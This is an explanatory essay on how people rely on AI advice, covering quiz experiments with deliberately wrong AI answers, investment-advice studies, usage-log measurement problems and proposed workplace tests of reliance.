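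Access to the AI also made people much more confident. In the second experiment, participants without payment rated their confidence at an average of 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. With payment, the averages were 38 and 74. Yet participants who had the AI but no payment gave the right answer to only one in ten questions.

This confidence cost the paid participants money. In the third experiment, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, and lost an average of half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of 6 cents per question, so they would have done better to leave every question blank.

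Marcoccia and colleagues argue that such deference can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Several newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Someone used to good answers from a chatbot could reasonably have expected this one to be right more than half the time, which is enough at these payoffs to make answering better than declining. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, following it would have earned 6 cents per question. Participants may have misjudged the AI's accuracy on an unusual kind of question. If so, telling people where AI tends to fail would help more than telling them to think harder.

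Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people decline as rarely when the advice is usually right. Because of the questions they chose, their results show what people do when the AI fails, but not how often it fails. If 5% of the questions an analyst asks are like the film questions, an 18-percentage-point drop on those lowers her overall accuracy by about one point. Good advice on the other 95% could easily make up for that. The more lasting harm might be that she no longer knows which of her answers are guesses.

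### Preferring human advice and following AI advice

People often say they would rather not take advice from AI, but in a 2026 study at City St George's, University of London, AI advice changed participants' investment decisions about as much as human advice did. According to *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей*, a report on the Ukrainian news site Ракурс, more than 1,250 participants first said whether they wanted investment advice from a person or an AI, and most preferred a person. They then made an investment decision with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned adviser, and could change their decision. Musso and Kappes (2023), from the same university, used a similar design in two smaller experiments, in which participants invested for 32 rounds and 26 rounds.

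Random assignment makes this result informative. In everyday life, someone who prefers human advisers can go to one, and nobody finds out how she would have responded to an AI. Her preference affects whom she asks, but once she has read a recommendation, she may judge it by whether it seems useful. Saying that one would refuse AI advice is therefore an especially poor guide to reliance when the advice arrives unasked, like the automatic answers in the last film experiment or the AI summary above a list of search results.

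AI and human advice can have a similar influence on people even if that influence is modest. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. An analyst who expects to sell 100 units and hears a forecast of 160 would then settle on about 120. If she moves this far whether the adviser is an AI or a human, her dislike of AI makes no difference, but she is still far from fully accepting the advice.

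Other research does find that people prefer human advice when making decisions. The Conversation's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, a 2024 article by researchers, describes a study in which 3,600 Americans imagined getting advice about the stock market. They were generally less likely to follow it if AI was involved. However, the study measured only intentions, and the City St George's participants also intended to avoid AI. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* reports a meta-analysis which found that people generally prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but rate AI advice just as highly when they don't. For example, they were more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommended it. The equal influence in the investment experiments may not extend to decisions in which people value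 empathy.

AI can be more persuasive than human advisers in finance. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who picked it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund were significantly less effective. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

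Shaw and Nave found that more trusting people follow more wrong advice. This is compatible with the City St George's result, despite seeming to conflict with it, if preferring an adviser is different from trusting one. An investor may prefer to talk to a person because she likes company or wants somebody to blame, and still expect the AI's figures to be right. The quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues showed a similar gap between what people said and what they did.

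People's own accounts of what influenced them have a similar weakness. InvestmentNews' *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust* (2026) reports a survey by the bank HSBC in which 57% of affluent American investors used AI for financial tasks. Only 7% said AI was the most influential factor in their latest investment decision. The 57% measures only adoption, and the 7% leaves out people who relied on AI but were influenced more by something else. An investor who asks an AI for ten funds to consider, and then lets her adviser pick one, may credit the adviser even though the AI excluded thousands of alternatives. The survey also can't detect influence that people didn't notice.

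### Investors who ignored nine recommendations in ten

Records of real behaviour avoid some of these problems. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* describes a 2026 study by Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman, who obtained the message histories of an AI investment adviser registered with the American financial regulator. Between February and June 2024, investors held 3,141 conversations with it and received 4,535 recommended portfolios. They invested in about 10% of these.

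That figure isn't directly comparable to the much higher 80% or 90% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, because the chatbot's users there had to answer each question, whereas an investor could close the window and do nothing. Many investors may just have been curious, and some asked for several portfolios and are unlikely to have wanted them all. About 14% of conversations led to a purchase, assuming none led to more than one. The records also can't show what investors would have bought without the AI, or whether they copied its ideas through another broker.

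The AI's recommendations were partly based on the investors' own ideas. Someone who mentions a particular share and then buys a recommended portfolio that includes it is recorded as accepting AI advice, but she may have planned to do roughly the same thing anyway. Investors who mentioned a specific share had 35.5% higher odds of investing. The records overstate reliance for this reason, but they would understate it if investors acted on the advice by buying elsewhere.

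The investors also seem to have accepted the worse recommendations. Moss and colleagues compared portfolios by Sharpe ratio, the return above that of a safe investment divided by how much returns fluctuate. The portfolios people bought had lower ratios than the ones they ignored, because they were riskier without earning more. Each additional message from the investor was associated with a 2.1% lower Sharpe ratio over the next two quarters, and the last portfolio in a conversation did worse than the first. Investors tended to steer the AI towards shares that had recently risen and a narrower range of shares.

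These people might therefore have done better by relying more on the advice, at least if they had accepted the first portfolio and sent no more messages. However, people who write more may like risk more, and two quarters is a short time to judge an investment. The comparison within conversations is more convincing because the investor is the same each time, though she may have asked for a riskier portfolio on purpose.

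People often accepted recommendations for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the advice. The odds of investing were 43.2% higher if the AI's tone was positive instead of neutral, and 61.6% higher if the conversation ended while the market was open. A provider could therefore raise acceptance by making the AI sound more optimistic, without improving its advice. An observer who saw the increase in the provider's records might conclude that the product had improved and customers had learned to trust it.

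These investors had chosen to use an AI adviser, so they were presumably more open to its advice than investors in general, yet they ignored most of it. High reliance in an experiment evidently doesn't guarantee high reliance when doing nothing is easy and a mistake could cost real savings.

### Whether reliance is rising

According to Ракурс, people in Britain and the United States increasingly turn to AI for advice even as their attitudes to it worsen, and young people both dislike it more and use it more than older people do. This describes growing adoption, which is not evidence that each user relies on AI more. New users might check all the advice they get, in which case average reliance among users would fall as their number grew.

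Reliance can rise or fall within a single session. In the experiments on repeated advice, people who got feedback relied less on an AI after seeing it fail. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that people who considered themselves financially expert accepted less advice as the session went on, although the advice was always appropriate and nobody told them whether it was right. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with one's own judgment. This suggests that reliance among confident professionals could fall with experience even if the AI never made a mistake. Kahr and co-authors found that trust grew among logistics professionals, but growing trust doesn't show that people check less.

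The experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues each lasted only six or seven questions, so they can't show what happens over months. Usage logs can cover months, but the average acceptance rate in them can rise even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose 100 analysts start using an assistant. Half of them accept 80% of its answers and half accept 40%, for an average of 60%. After six months, 10 of the first group and 40 of the second have quit. The average among the 50 remaining users is 72%, though each accepts the same share of answers as before.

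Acceptance can also rise because users learn what to ask. An analyst who finds that the assistant is good at seasonal products and bad at new ones may stop asking about new ones. She then accepts a larger share of its answers, even if she still checks each one. The developer may also have released a better model, so that more answers are worth accepting. To find out whether she has become less careful, a researcher would have to test her twice with similar tasks and equally good advice, planting a few errors each time to see whether she catches fewer the second time.

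Reliance is also hard to measure when an AI system carries out a task in several steps. Such a system may ask the user to approve each step, or may let them approve all steps in advance. More automatic approval might mean less checking, or it might mean that users inspect the finished work instead of each step. Someone can also approve each step by hand without reading it. Approval records are useful evidence about reliance only if other evidence shows when people examined the work.

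Developers have the most detailed logs, but each sees only what happens in its own product. A log may count an answer as accepted unchecked when the user checked it in another window, or as ignored when she read it and typed it into her report herself. Developers also choose which figures to publish, and they have reasons to prefer ones that make their users look satisfied or careful. These logs are more reliable for tracking how reliance on the same tasks changes over time than for measuring its overall level, as long as the product doesn't change much.

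### Testing for early experience and peer influence

A firm could test whether early experience with an AI assistant has lasting effects by randomly assigning some analysts to start using it in May, when it is poor, and others in July, after a major improvement. If the May group still accepts less of the assistant's advice in December, bad early experience may be the reason. The assignment has to be random because people who volunteer to start first are probably keener on AI.

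Such a study would also have to track people who quit. Suppose that 30 of 100 analysts in the May group gave up after bad results, that nobody in the July group did, and that everyone who still uses the assistant accepts 70% of its advice. Logs of active users would show no difference between the groups. Across everyone who started, however, the May group would accept 49% of the advice and the July group 70%. The whole effect of early experience would come from people who no longer appear in the logs. The hot stove effect predicts that people will quit in this way after bad early results.

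The peer influence on checking that Biswas simulated is harder to isolate in a workplace. If analysts on one team check 60% of answers and those on another check 20%, habits may have spread within the teams, or the second team may just have tighter deadlines. Assigning new analysts to teams at random wouldn't separate these explanations, because a newcomer gets her team's deadlines along with her colleagues. A more informative test would be to assign newcomers who are known to check often to some teams and not others, and then see whether the people already there begin to check more.
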